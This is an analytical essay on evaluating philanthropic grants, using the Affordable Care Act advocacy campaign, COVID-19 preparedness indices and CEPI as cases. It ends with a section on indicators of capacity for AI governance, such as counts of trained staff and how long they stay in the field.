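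Other foundations had paid for much of the work behind this agreement. The largest, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on health coverage, quality and cost since 1972. It backed away from national reform after conservatives accused it of helping Clinton, and returned in the early 2000s. It then paid for studies of what happens to people without insurance, and brought the former head of the insurers' lobby together with the consumer advocates he used to fight. The Kaiser Family Foundation and the Commonwealth Fund supplied surveys and policy analysis. In November 2008 the Senate Finance Committee published a reform plan, and Soskis found that its footnotes cited work from all three foundations extensively.

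In Massachusetts, a foundation set up by the state's main insurer had paid for studies of how to cover everyone and what it would cost. But the prospect of losing $385 million in federal money over two years if the state did nothing probably mattered more. The conservative Heritage Foundation had prepared the governor's first plan, including the requirement to buy insurance. Heritage's donors therefore have some claim to credit for the 2010 law, even though most of them presumably opposed it.

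Soskis conducted 36 interviews, mostly with funders, advocates and policy experts, and a few with congressional staff. Many interviewees were sure that philanthropy as a whole had mattered, but they couldn't isolate the effect of any one grant. Soskis thought the best summary came from Doneg McDonough, HCAN's legislative director, who said there was "just no way" reform would have passed without the outside campaigns that foundations paid for, but "beyond that, it gets a little fuzzy". In *History of Philanthropy Case Study*, Griffes (2015) summarised the study for Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned it, and described philanthropy's role as critical but not easy to quantify.

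It is reasonable to be more confident that the foundations' combined funding mattered than that any single report or rally did. Taking away one report or rally changes little because others remain, while taking away all foundation funding since 1994 would remove most of the research and many of the organisers. But McDonough worked for HCAN, and many of the others who were sure the combined funding mattered had also received or given the money. Jonathan Oberlander, a health policy scholar at the University of North Carolina, disagreed with them, at least about the research. He thought a newly elected Democratic president would have attempted reform with or without the reports, and that a Republican House would have ignored them.

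The main histories of the Act also give philanthropy little weight. Paul Starr, Steven Brill and the former senator Tom Daschle credit politicians and the health industry. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since historians who interview politicians will mostly hear about politicians. Skocpol and a colleague interviewed Washington insiders, especially in the Senate, and all of the insiders dismissed HCAN. The accounts that praise HCAN most have the opposite problem. Soskis relied heavily on books by Richard Kirsch, who ran HCAN, and Marc Stier, who ran its Pennsylvania branch.

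### Contribution analysis

Stated exactly, Atlantic's claim is one of attribution, that without the $26.5 million the Act would not have become law in 2010. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, advise funders not to demand proof of attribution, because they think such demands usually lead to wrong conclusions and set allies against each other. They recommend looking for evidence of contribution instead, and cite the evaluator John Mayne, who developed contribution analysis.

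The evaluator writes down each step by which the grant was supposed to produce the result, then collects evidence for every step and for other things that could have caused it. She looks for more evidence where the account is weakest, and revises it. For Atlantic, the steps are roughly these:

1. Without Atlantic, HCAN would have had far less money.
2. The money paid for campaigning that would not otherwise have happened.
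3. The campaigning changed what some members of Congress did.
4. Those changes decided whether the Act passed.

The evidence for the first step is good. Atlantic provided more than half of HCAN's budget, gave the money early, and did not make HCAN earn it in instalments. Few foundations could legally have done the same, though the unions and Soros might have given more.

Kirsch told Soskis that the state groups had too little money of their own for a long national campaign. Soskis found this persuasive but did not check it. He suggested picking a few groups at random and comparing their budgets before and after HCAN's money arrived, which would test the second step with little effort. One reason to run this test is that HCAN paid its partners for delivering agreed numbers of events and press mentions, which Stier says tempted everyone to exaggerate.

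The last two steps are much harder to establish. If an evaluator thinks each step is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so an account can be convincing at every step and still be more likely false than true.

Atlantic commissioned its own evaluation from two consultants, Dan Cramer and Tom Novick. They listed eight traits of successful advocacy campaigns, assessed how fully HCAN had them, and concluded "with certainty" that HCAN was a major contributor. Their report is useful for learning what HCAN's partners thought of it. But a campaign can have all eight traits and still lose, so having them doesn't show that HCAN caused the result.

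"Contribution" can also be too easy a standard to meet. Almost every group that worked on the Act contributed something, and a funder choosing between two grants needs to know which contributed more. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, think formal methods can't settle this and call advocacy evaluation "a form of trained judgment". They are probably right that the final weighing takes judgment, but evidence can still rule out some claims.

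### Process tracing

Process tracing looks within a single case for the evidence that each step should have left behind. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts this evidence by how much it can prove. A hoop test looks for something that must be there if the claim is true. A claim that fails is eliminated, but one that passes may still be false. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding it nearly confirms the claim, but not finding it weakens the claim only slightly, because true claims often leave no such evidence. Some evidence can serve as both tests, but it is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators.

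The difference is easier to see with invented probabilities. Each row starts from even odds that the claim is true.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

The claim that Atlantic's money created the agreement among reformers fails a hoop test, because the money would have had to come first. Massachusetts enacted the main elements of the plan in 2006, a year before Atlantic's first planning grant. HCAN may still have helped hold the agreement together, as several of Soskis's interviewees believed.

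If HCAN changed a member's vote, it must have been active in the district before the member decided. It usually was, but this is very weak evidence that it changed votes. HCAN had planned to work in the districts of virtually all Democrats in Congress, so an evaluator would expect to find it in the districts of most members who voted yes, whether or not it influenced any of them.

The vote of Betsy Markey, a Colorado Democrat, shows how hard it is to explain a single vote. Kirsch wrote that constituent pressure organised by an HCAN affiliate moved her to support the Act. Her former spokesman told Soskis that HCAN had very little to do with it. She voted against the House bill in November 2009, after months of HCAN pressure, and voted yes in March 2010, after the Senate had dealt with her main concerns. This timing fits the spokesman's account better, but he had good reason to present her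 as independent, and the pressure may have mattered more once the bill was closer to what she wanted.

The strongest evidence of HCAN's influence is what legislators and their staff said. Representative Rob Andrews of New Jersey told Kirsch that Democrats could never have won over their newest House members without HCAN. A member of Representative Chris Carney's staff told Stier that HCAN had made Carney's yes vote possible. But both remarks were reported by HCAN's own people, who heard them from allies with good reason to be gracious, and Stier himself advises being skeptical of such remarks.

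Soskis gives more weight to what offices did before the votes. Stier reports that the office of Kathy Dahlkemper, another Pennsylvania Democrat, often contacted HCAN to say that calls were running against the bill and HCAN had better get busy. These requests suggest that the office thought HCAN's help was useful. But Stier adds that the office wanted to be able to say she was voting with her district, which a member might want even after deciding to vote yes. A dated note from her staff saying that she would vote no unless more supporters called would be much closer to a smoking gun.

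Such evidence does exist for Massachusetts. A Senate committee's first draft of the bill copied language from the state's law. Lawyers working separately would have been very unlikely to write the same sentences, even if they had the same idea.

### Eliminating rival causes

An evaluator can also test Atlantic's claim by listing everything else that could have produced the Act and trying to rule each one out. If another cause was enough by itself, HCAN wasn't needed. The evidence in the table comes from Soskis and Skocpol.

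| Rival cause | Evidence for it | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic majorities | The Senate bill passed without a Republican vote | Clinton had majorities in both houses too, and failed |
| An agreed plan | By 2008 the main candidates wanted nearly the same thing | Why Democrats carried on when the bill nearly died in January 2010 |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi | One congressional aide called her the only reason the Act exists | How she persuaded members who feared their voters |
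| Other campaigns | Obama's campaign organisation made 1.5 million calls to Congress, against 873,000 from HCAN | Who supported members in safe districts, where Atlantic's evaluators found only HCAN at work |
| Changes to the bill | Markey voted yes only after the Senate revised it | Votes by members who had no such objection |

The evidence doesn't rule out any of these, and a couple of them would have been enough to explain most of the votes. HCAN's best case for credit is the crisis of January 2010. Scott Brown, a Republican, won a special election in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost the sixtieth Senate vote they needed to overcome a filibuster. Some senior Democrats wanted to settle for a smaller bill. HCAN kept pressing for the full one, and two congressional aides told Soskis that this helped keep it alive, though one added that many other organisations had done the same.

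Elimination works best when only one explanation can be true, as in a murder with a single killer. In a 2019 addendum, Collier notes that rival explanations often overlap or work together. Pelosi and HCAN clearly worked together. HCAN told her office how many calls and visits each wavering member was getting, and she could use the figures when members said their voters opposed the bill. Giving Pelosi 60 per cent of the credit and HCAN 10 per cent would make little sense if her persuasion depended partly on HCAN's numbers.

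Some of HCAN's work may have hurt the reform effort. It campaigned for a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one, long after most insiders thought the Senate would never accept it. Pelosi's health adviser thought the campaign drew attention away from subsidies and Medicaid. Others thought it kept the left loyal and let moderates take credit for removing the public option. An evaluator who counts only the helpful effects will overstate the grant's value.

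HCAN probably strengthened some members' support and plausibly secured a few votes. It is still unclear whether the Act would have failed without Atlantic. One careful evaluator could put the chance at 5 per cent and another at 40, and the existing evidence would not show which was closer.

### The climate campaign that failed

The same Congress did not pass another large reform with rich backers: cap and trade, in which the government limits total greenhouse gas emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit within that limit. Environmental groups and more than two dozen company heads formed the US Climate Action Partnership in 2007 to negotiate a bill. The House passed one in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The Senate never voted on it, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010.

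The climate campaign failed despite being well funded. Skocpol estimates that foundations and wealthy donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars, surely more than health reformers spent on similar preparation. Al Gore's climate organisation alone had $80–100 million a year. Skocpol argues that the two campaigns had different results because of how the money was spent. Climate donors paid for negotiations with business and for advertising, while Atlantic paid for a network that could put pressure on Democrats in their own districts. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the climate partnership counted on business to deliver the crucial Republican votes. In the end, no Republican senator would support the bill.

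The two bills also needed different votes, which complicates Skocpol's argument, though it is attractive and her study is the most detailed comparison of the two campaigns. Health reform could pass with Democrats alone, but cap and trade needed Republicans because Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose it. In the House, 44 Democrats voted against cap and trade, and it passed only because eight Republicans voted for it. An equally good network of progressive groups might have held every friendly Democrat in the Senate and still fallen well short of 60 votes.

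The climate side had organisers too. The Clean Energy Works campaign reportedly sent about 200 of them into 28 states, but it began only in the summer of 2009, after the House had voted, whereas HCAN had been building its network since 2008. The two cases therefore fit the idea that early preparation matters about as well as they fit Skocpol's view that local pressure does. With only two cases, nobody can separate these explanations from each other or from the difference in votes. The older comparison between Clinton's failure and Obama's success and the comparison between the Nunn-Aspin and Nunn-Lugar bills have the same weakness, because too much changed at once.

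The comparison is better at ruling out simple explanations. Money was not enough to pass a bill. The recession can't explain the different results by itself, since Congress considered both bills during it. Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) reports that leaders of two big environmental groups blamed Obama for putting health first. But the climate bill passed the House more than four months before the health bill did, and Obama helped round up votes for the climate bill.

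The climate campaign also shows that a disaster related to a bill can make the bill harder to pass if its supporters have made the wrong compromises. In April 2010 an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused an enormous spill. The Exxon Valdez spill had broken a deadlock in Congress, but Skocpol writes that this one made a climate deal harder because the proposed compromises included benefits for senators from oil states.

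### How credit adds up to more than 100 per cent

Suppose one foundation pays $75 million for the research behind a law and another pays $25 million for the campaign to pass it. The law is worth $1 billion and passes only with both grants. Each foundation can truthfully say that there would have been no law without its grant, so its grant made a difference of $1 billion. Together they claim $2 billion, twice what the law is worth.

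Both are being honest. Each has compared the world as it is with the world without its own grant, and assumed that the other grant stays in place. The mistake is to add their claims together, and the total grows with the number of participants. The health bill had exactly the 60 Senate votes it needed in December 2009, so anyone who secured a single senator's vote could claim full credit for the Act, and 60 such people would claim 6,000 per cent. Stier noticed this problem with a protest march he had helped with. He wrote that when a law passes with few votes to spare, people can claim that almost every major action affected the result.

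The funders' shares of credit can also add up to too little. If either grant alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither funder gets any credit for a $1 billion law. Carnegie, MacArthur and Ford may have been in this position before the Soviet collapse.

| | Both grants necessary | Either grant enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lost without the research grant | $1 billion | $0 |
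| Lost without the campaign grant | $1 billion | $0 |
| Sum of the two claims | 200% | 0% |
| Shapley share of each funder | 50% | 50% |

The last row uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that always makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. Each funder's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the funders could arrive. The second funder to arrive adds everything when both grants are necessary, and the first adds everything when either is enough, so each funder's share is half in both cases. The rule is fair, but it gives the same answer in two situations that call for opposite decisions. A funder who learns that the other grant is already certain should pay if both are necessary and keep its money if either is enough.

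Double counting can lead funders to make bad investments as well as overstate their results in annual reports. If each of the two necessary grants cost $600 million, each funder would expect a $1 billion benefit for $600 million and might approve its grant. Together they would have spent $1.2 billion to get $1 billion. Before either commits, they should compare the total cost with the total benefit. Each can weigh the full $1 billion against its own cost only once the other's money is certain.

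More work was also needed after the Act passed. Booth interviewed funders for *Could Foundations Have Mounted a Better Defense of the ACA?* after House Republicans had voted more than sixty times to repeal all or part of it. Steve McConnell, formerly of Atlantic, said passing the Act now looked like the easiest part. The California Endowment put tens of millions of dollars into telling Californians about the Medicaid expansion. If that work was also necessary for people to benefit, its funders can claim credit for the same benefits, and the total credit claimed rises again.

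A funder can often decide whether to make a grant without knowing its share of the credit. The Act aimed to insure more than 30 million people. If Atlantic's grant raised the chance of passage by just one percentage point, it bought coverage for 300,000 people in expectation, at about $88 each, not counting the public money that pays for the insurance. That looks like a bargain, but so would a grant to almost any group in the campaign, and Atlantic would still have needed evidence about which groups could change votes.

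### Collecting the evidence in time

Much of the missing evidence about HCAN would have been easy to collect in 2009 and is probably lost now. Morariu and Brennan (2009), in *Effective Advocacy Evaluation*, warn that evaluation after the fact is poorly suited to crediting any one organisation. Yet in a survey they describe, only a quarter of 211 advocacy groups had evaluated their advocacy. A funder who wants to judge a grant after a crisis has to start collecting evidence before the crisis.

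She should begin by writing down what she expects, with probabilities. In early 2009 Atlantic could have asked an outside analyst to estimate how each wavering Democrat would vote with and without HCAN's work. Stier later proposed comparing HCAN's weekly reports on calls, visits and press coverage with how each member voted, allowing for the district's politics and the money on the other side, but he never did it. In 2008 HCAN tested a mailing by withholding it from one group of women and polling both groups. The women who received it moved further towards the Democratic candidate. Withholding field work from a few randomly chosen districts would have shown whether it changed local opinion, though probably not whether it changed the final vote.

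In 2023, the programme officer could have recorded a prediction that if a bill on AI incidents appeared, it would contain the definition of an incident written by the team drafting such a law, and its sponsors would have called the team before introducing it. She should also have written down how likely each would be if the grant had made no difference. Without those estimates, she can't tell later whether a correct prediction is evidence that the grant helped.

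The grantees should save every draft with its date, along with emails from legislative staff, call logs and notes of who asked for what. An unusual phrase that appears in the team's draft in March and in a senator's bill in November is strong evidence of influence, provided nobody else published it first. The funder should also ask for documents that count against the grant. Grantees have a reason to discard these, so she should collect copies every few months and give them to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the result.

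After the vote, the evaluator should talk to officials and opponents as well as grantees. Soskis tried to reach more congressional staff, with limited success, and he names no interviewee who spoke for the insurers or the US Chamber of Commerce. Five large insurers had channelled $86.2 million to the Chamber for a campaign against reform, so its strategists must have had a view of which groups were making them lose votes. Opponents also have reasons to mislead, since a powerful enemy helps to explain a defeat, but their reasons differ from the grantees'. Before mentioning the grantee, the evaluator should ask each interviewee what changed their mind or their plans, because polite people will say something kind about a grant once they know she is evaluating it.

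## Do readiness scores predict performance? Evidence from COVID-19

Nobody scored Carnegie's arms-control network in 1988, so we can't know whether a good score would have predicted its usefulness in 1991. Pandemic preparedness is one of the few fields where researchers can check whether readiness scores predict performance. In October 2019 two American organisations published readiness scores for 195 countries, and within three months a new coronavirus had begun to spread between countries.

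### Two ways to score a country

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the Global Health Security Index (GHS Index). Open Philanthropy, the Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation supported the project, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. Researchers used published information to answer 140 questions about each country. The questions fall into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, treating patients, keeping international commitments, and a "risk environment" covering factors such as political stability, inequality and public confidence in government. Each country gets a total score between 0 and 100. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported an average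 of 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5.

The World Health Organization (WHO) already had its own assessment, the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), launched after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16. Governments volunteer for it, and outside experts check the results in 19 technical areas, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. WHO meant it to give each country a baseline for measuring its own progress. Politicians and researchers also used it to rank countries, which WHO had not intended, by averaging the 19 areas into a "ReadyScore" from 0 to 100.

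The two scores agree closely. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.82 between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So if one fails to predict performance, the other probably does too.

### The best-prepared countries seemed to do worst

Haider and colleagues first looked at how fast countries found the virus. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. The median time from 31 December to the first detected case was 26 days for countries in the index's top band, 30 for those in the middle band and 27 for those in the bottom band. The risk of importing the virus, estimated from air travel out of four Chinese cities, explained the timing far better than either score did, as one would expect, because a country can't detect a virus before it arrives.

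By 1 July 2020, countries with higher scores had reported more deaths per million people, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. Neither score predicted deaths after adjusting for the share of people aged 65 or over. Each additional percentage point in that share was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths.

The results depended partly on when they were measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between their scores and their death rates was 0.52, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to do worse. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. An evaluator would have judged the index worse than useless in the summer of 2020 but a success a year later. With so few countries, one or two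 could account for much of either correlation.

In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022), Markovic, Salom and colleagues attributed the reversed pattern largely to misclassified deaths, older populations, and epidemics that started earlier in richer countries.

### Missing deaths and older people

Readiness scores reward countries for having tests, doctors and a working death registry, which countries also need to report COVID-19 deaths. A better-prepared country therefore reports a larger share of its COVID-19 deaths. One post-mortem study in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

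Researchers avoid this problem by using excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected in a normal period. This measure changes the ranking of countries a good deal. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* gives estimates from The Economist in which Russia, Mexico, Turkey and India all had more excess deaths per million people than the United States or Brazil.

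In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths in the 300 days after a country's first case. With an adjustment for missing deaths, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and with a further adjustment for age, 10 per cent fewer. Only the last figure is reasonably distinguishable from zero, and only just.

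The best-known study to find a benefit is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. It covers 183 countries and the excess deaths of 2020 and 2021. For each country, the researchers worked out how many people would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate, and divided the actual excess deaths by that number:

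$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_{\text{ages}} (\text{US death rate at that age}) \times (\text{people of that age})}$$

A ratio of 2 means that a country lost twice as many people as it would have at American death rates, given the size and age of its population. The correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality was slightly positive (0.11) before this adjustment for age and negative (−0.39) after it. Among countries with the same income per head, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, a sizeable difference given that the average ratio for the world's population was 1.79.

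### Why the studies still disagree

Ledesma and colleagues took their excess death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. When they used estimates from WHO or The Economist instead, the benefit disappeared. Governments in almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia don't record deaths reliably, so all three teams rely on statistical models there. For countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. IHME's estimates imply that badly prepared countries had very high death tolls that went unrecorded, while WHO's imply that many of these countries had fairly low ones.

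The researchers prefer IHME's figures because the other two seem to depend more on officially reported deaths. Their argument is fair, but several of them worked for NTI, which helps produce the index. To their credit, they put the contrary results in their summary. Their main result is also statistically weaker than it looks. Because they tested 57 measures, they set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.0009. After they adjusted for income, the overall score had a p-value of 0.0015, which misses the threshold, although the corrected confidence interval they report excludes zero. Of the six categories, only the risk environment clearly met the threshold.

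Other researchers objected in 2024 that such studies must account properly for national income. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson summarise their 2025 study, which tried to meet this criticism. They also used only the 2019 scores, which nobody could have adjusted in light of the pandemic, and separated islands from other countries. They found a clear benefit from higher scores in non-island countries but none in islands.

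The largest study to find no benefit is Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues' *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022). They examined how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, rather than total deaths.

| Study | Countries | Outcome | Allowed for | Difference with a higher GHS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Infections per head, and deaths per infection | Age, income, season, altitude, body weight and others | None that was meaningful |
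| Ledesma and colleagues, IHME deaths | 183 | Excess deaths | Age, income | Mortality ratio 0.21 lower for 5 points |
| Ledesma and colleagues, WHO or Economist deaths | 183 | Excess deaths | Age, income | None |
| Boyd and colleagues, non-islands | 142 | Excess deaths | Age, income, corruption | 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 for 10 points, starting from 100 |
| Boyd and colleagues, islands | 47 | Excess deaths | Age, income, corruption | None |

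Bollyky's team also used IHME's estimates, so the choice of death figures can't explain why they found no link with preparedness. Analysing infections and the risk of dying from one separately may partly explain it. If preparedness slightly reduces both, a study could fail to detect either effect alone but still detect their combined effect on deaths. Infection estimates are also less reliable than death estimates, which makes weak relationships harder to detect. The newer study by Boyd and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because its death estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which IHME leads.

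The question is still disputed. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, states that studies have found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes. *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026) attributes such views to bad early data, and advises researchers to ask what might be wrong with an analysis when its result contradicts well-founded expectations. The advice is good, but applying it only to unwelcome results biases the evidence. If the first studies had shown prepared countries doing well, far fewer people would have looked for errors in them.

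There is now good reason to think the early finding that better-prepared countries did worse was false. The evidence that they lost fewer people is weaker. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, at least outside island countries, but the evidence for it depends heavily on one institute's estimates for countries that don't record most deaths.

### What the scores left out

The United States had the highest readiness score, but only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues point to differences in control strategies between states, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public, none of which better laboratories would have fixed.

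Bollyky and colleagues conclude more generally that the scores miss the effects of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. They are probably right, but their own data support this only indirectly. They found no significant relationship between infections or deaths and populist leadership, electoral democracy, government effectiveness or state fragility. About 60 per cent of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained, and leadership is only one possible explanation. Their political measures may also have been too crude. It is hard to infer from a president's past populist campaign whether he listened to epidemiologists in March 2020. Ledesma's team, using different outcomes, did find lower mortality where government was more effective.

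The evidence on trust is better. Countries where more people trusted the government, or one another, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40 per cent of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government about 13 per cent. But it may well not be causal, because trust tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, and these could have spread the virus in other ways. Trust could plausibly have reduced infections through vaccination, since uptake was higher in the more trusting middle-income and high-income countries. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also found lower mortality where trust was higher within a single country, so differences between national governments can't be the whole explanation.

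The GHS Index counted public confidence in government, but only as one item within the risk environment, so a country could do badly on it and still rank near the top. The JEE has no comparable category. In both studies that found a benefit, the risk environment had the strongest link with lower mortality. Some of the apparent benefit of preparedness may therefore come from political stability and good governance, which health grants can't provide.

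The islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 193 elsewhere, regardless of their readiness scores. Many of them closed their borders for long periods. Geography made this possible, but governments still had to decide to do it and keep the public's consent. Boyd and colleagues cite further work linking a deliberate strategy of keeping the virus out with low mortality.

### CEPI: an institution built for the next epidemic

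Philanthropists more often have to judge a single organisation than a whole country. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) began work in 2017 to have vaccines ready for future epidemics. According to Wellcome's *CEPI can develop new vaccines to fight epidemics*, its founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum. By January 2020 it had raised over $750 million of its $1 billion target and committed more than $456 million.

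Some of this money went to vaccines against known threats such as Lassa fever and MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The rest went to platforms, which are vaccine-making methods that developers can adapt to a new virus by inserting its genetic or protein sequence. CEPI had promised the American company Inovio up to $56 million for DNA vaccines against MERS and Lassa fever. It had also promised the University of Queensland up to $10.6 million for a "molecular clamp", which holds a viral protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise, and Imperial College London up to $8.4 million for an RNA platform.

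Chinese scientists identified the new coronavirus on 7 January 2020. On 23 January CEPI (2020) announced in *CEPI to fund three programmes to develop vaccines against the novel coronavirus* that it would fund work by Inovio, Queensland and Moderna, an American company with a messenger RNA platform. CEPI hoped to get from a virus's genetic sequence to a clinical trial in 16 weeks. It soon added the German company CureVac, and the drug company GSK offered CEPI's partners its adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to a vaccine.

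Moderna was the only one of the first three developers that was new to CEPI, and the only one whose vaccine came into wide use. Queensland abandoned its candidate in December 2020 because it caused false positives in HIV tests. An evaluator visiting CEPI in 2019 would naturally have inspected the Inovio and Queensland projects, since CEPI had already funded them. But CEPI was most useful in January 2020 because it could choose a new partner and promise it money within about two weeks. To do this, it needed uncommitted funds, staff who knew the developers, and permission to act quickly. Carnegie's network similarly had the right people in 1991 but wrote its proposals during the crisis.

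CEPI can plausibly claim to have sped up Moderna's vaccine by some days or weeks at most. Scientists at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a US government agency, had designed the vaccine with the company, and NIAID was also to carry out the safety studies and the first human trial. CEPI was to pay for making the vaccine for this early stage. Moderna already had partnerships with two other US government agencies, DARPA and BARDA, so someone else would probably have paid if CEPI hadn't, though perhaps not as soon. As with the Nunn-Lugar Act, time gained at the start is valuable only if the later steps also finish sooner.

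Governments and companies paid for most of the large trials and factories that followed, and Pfizer and BioNTech developed their vaccine without CEPI's money. CEPI later supported other vaccines, including the one from Oxford and AstraZeneca, so it contributed more to the whole effort than to Moderna's success. But the world would surely have had COVID-19 vaccines without CEPI. The stronger case for its early grants is that they cheaply backed several developers before anyone knew which would succeed.

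### Using a score to make decisions

A leading indicator is something measurable now that is thought to predict performance in a later crisis. The GHS Index is a fairly good example by the standards of such things, and it still tells a funder little about any one country. Take Ledesma's correlation of −0.39 at face value, and assume that scores and mortality ratios both roughly follow a bell curve. For two countries picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher score has the lower mortality is

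$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.39)}{\pi} \approx 0.63$$

A coin flip would be right half the time. The risk environment category alone, which has a correlation of −0.59, would be right about 70 per cent of the time. Part of this small advantage comes from national income, which anyone can look up for free. A funder who pays for an indicator should therefore check whether it predicts better than the facts she already has.

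An evaluator can't wait for a pandemic to test an indicator, but smaller outbreaks happen every year. In pre-pandemic data, Boyd and colleagues found that a GHS Index score 10 points higher was associated with a 4.8 per cent lower share of deaths from communicable diseases. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* links higher JEE scores in 96 countries with lower mortality from infections other than COVID-19, but found that the scores predicted little about COVID-19 itself. An indicator that doesn't predict outcomes in ordinary outbreaks is probably worthless, but one that does may still fail when the crisis is larger and politicians take over from the usual officials.

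Supporters of the two scores reply that neither was designed to predict how a country would do in a pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues call the GHS Index an inventory of resources and plans. That defence is reasonable for a health ministry that wants a list of gaps. But a donor who pays to fill the gaps is assuming that countries with fewer of them will do better, and needs to know whether that is true.

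An inventory mostly records what a country possesses. In Ledesma's data, having a national emergency plan was not significantly related to mortality after adjusting for income. Nor was exercising those plans, for example in a simulated pandemic, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Records of how plans and institutions were used would be more informative, such as how many days a laboratory took to produce a working test in the last outbreak, whether the health minister followed the plan, and how long a funder took to sign a contract. In 2019, an evaluator could have asked CEPI to show how quickly it could approve a grant to a developer it had never worked with. That would have been a better indication of how CEPI would perform in January 2020 than the size of its portfolio.

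Politics limits what even a good measure of readiness can predict. Suppose one country could carry out 90 per cent of an ideal response, but its leaders have only a 20 per cent chance of ordering it. Another could carry out half of one, and its leaders have a 60 per cent chance of ordering it. The expected response is 18 per cent of the ideal in the first country and 30 per cent in the second, although any inventory of capacity would rank the first far higher. A funder deciding where to add capacity should therefore estimate the chance that leaders will use it, and record that estimate separately from the readiness score. Otherwise, when a leader ignores a good plan, the funder may wrongly blame the people who wrote it.

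## Measuring people, institutions and policy ideas in AI governance

AI governance capacity is the staff, legal powers, technical skill, relationships and worked-out proposals that a society can use to respond to problems caused by AI. Nobody has yet checked a measure of this capacity against a major crisis. Researchers did check health security scores after COVID-19, and found that they predicted little about any one country. Evaluators of AI governance work therefore have to choose leading indicators on weaker grounds. They can ask what similar programmes have achieved in other fields, what mattered in past crises, and how easily a grantee could report a good number without being better prepared.

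### People

| Indicator | How to measure it | What it should predict | How a grantee could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number trained | Count those who finish, by years of experience | How many candidates employers can choose from | Shorten the course, or count everyone who enrols |
| Share still in the field after two and five years | Look up every graduate, not just those who answer a survey | How fast readiness decays | Define "the field" broadly, or lose touch with people who leave |
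| Posts held in government | List each post's duties and end date, and check with the employer | Whether officials will have expert help in the first days | Count internships, or people who already worked there |
| People free for urgent work within a week | Get written consent from each person and their employer | How fast the first response will be | List willing people without asking their employers |

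The number of people trained is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least useful. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, but finds that the field lacks senior people to supervise them. Information on governance is scarcer. Żurek found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy work, guesses that several hundred people finish them each year, and reports that at least a few did not fill all their places. Her limited evidence on hiring suggests a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who know both the technology and the policy. A minister in a crisis needs people like these, and recent graduates can't replace them, however many are trained.

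The share still in the field gives the funder an estimate of the decay rate *d*, which she otherwise has to guess. If a share *S* of graduates remains after *t* years, then

$$d = -\frac{\ln S}{t}$$

If 80 per cent remain after two years, *d* is about 0.11, and 57 per cent should remain after five. She should still check at five years, because people may leave in a group when their first grants run out. She also has to decide beforehand who counts as in the field. In the 2024 survey by MATS, a research fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, three alumni described their work as AI capabilities, meaning that it makes AI more powerful. Two of them were working on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, at Anthropic. They might be very useful in a crisis, but Anthropic would decide whether they could help.

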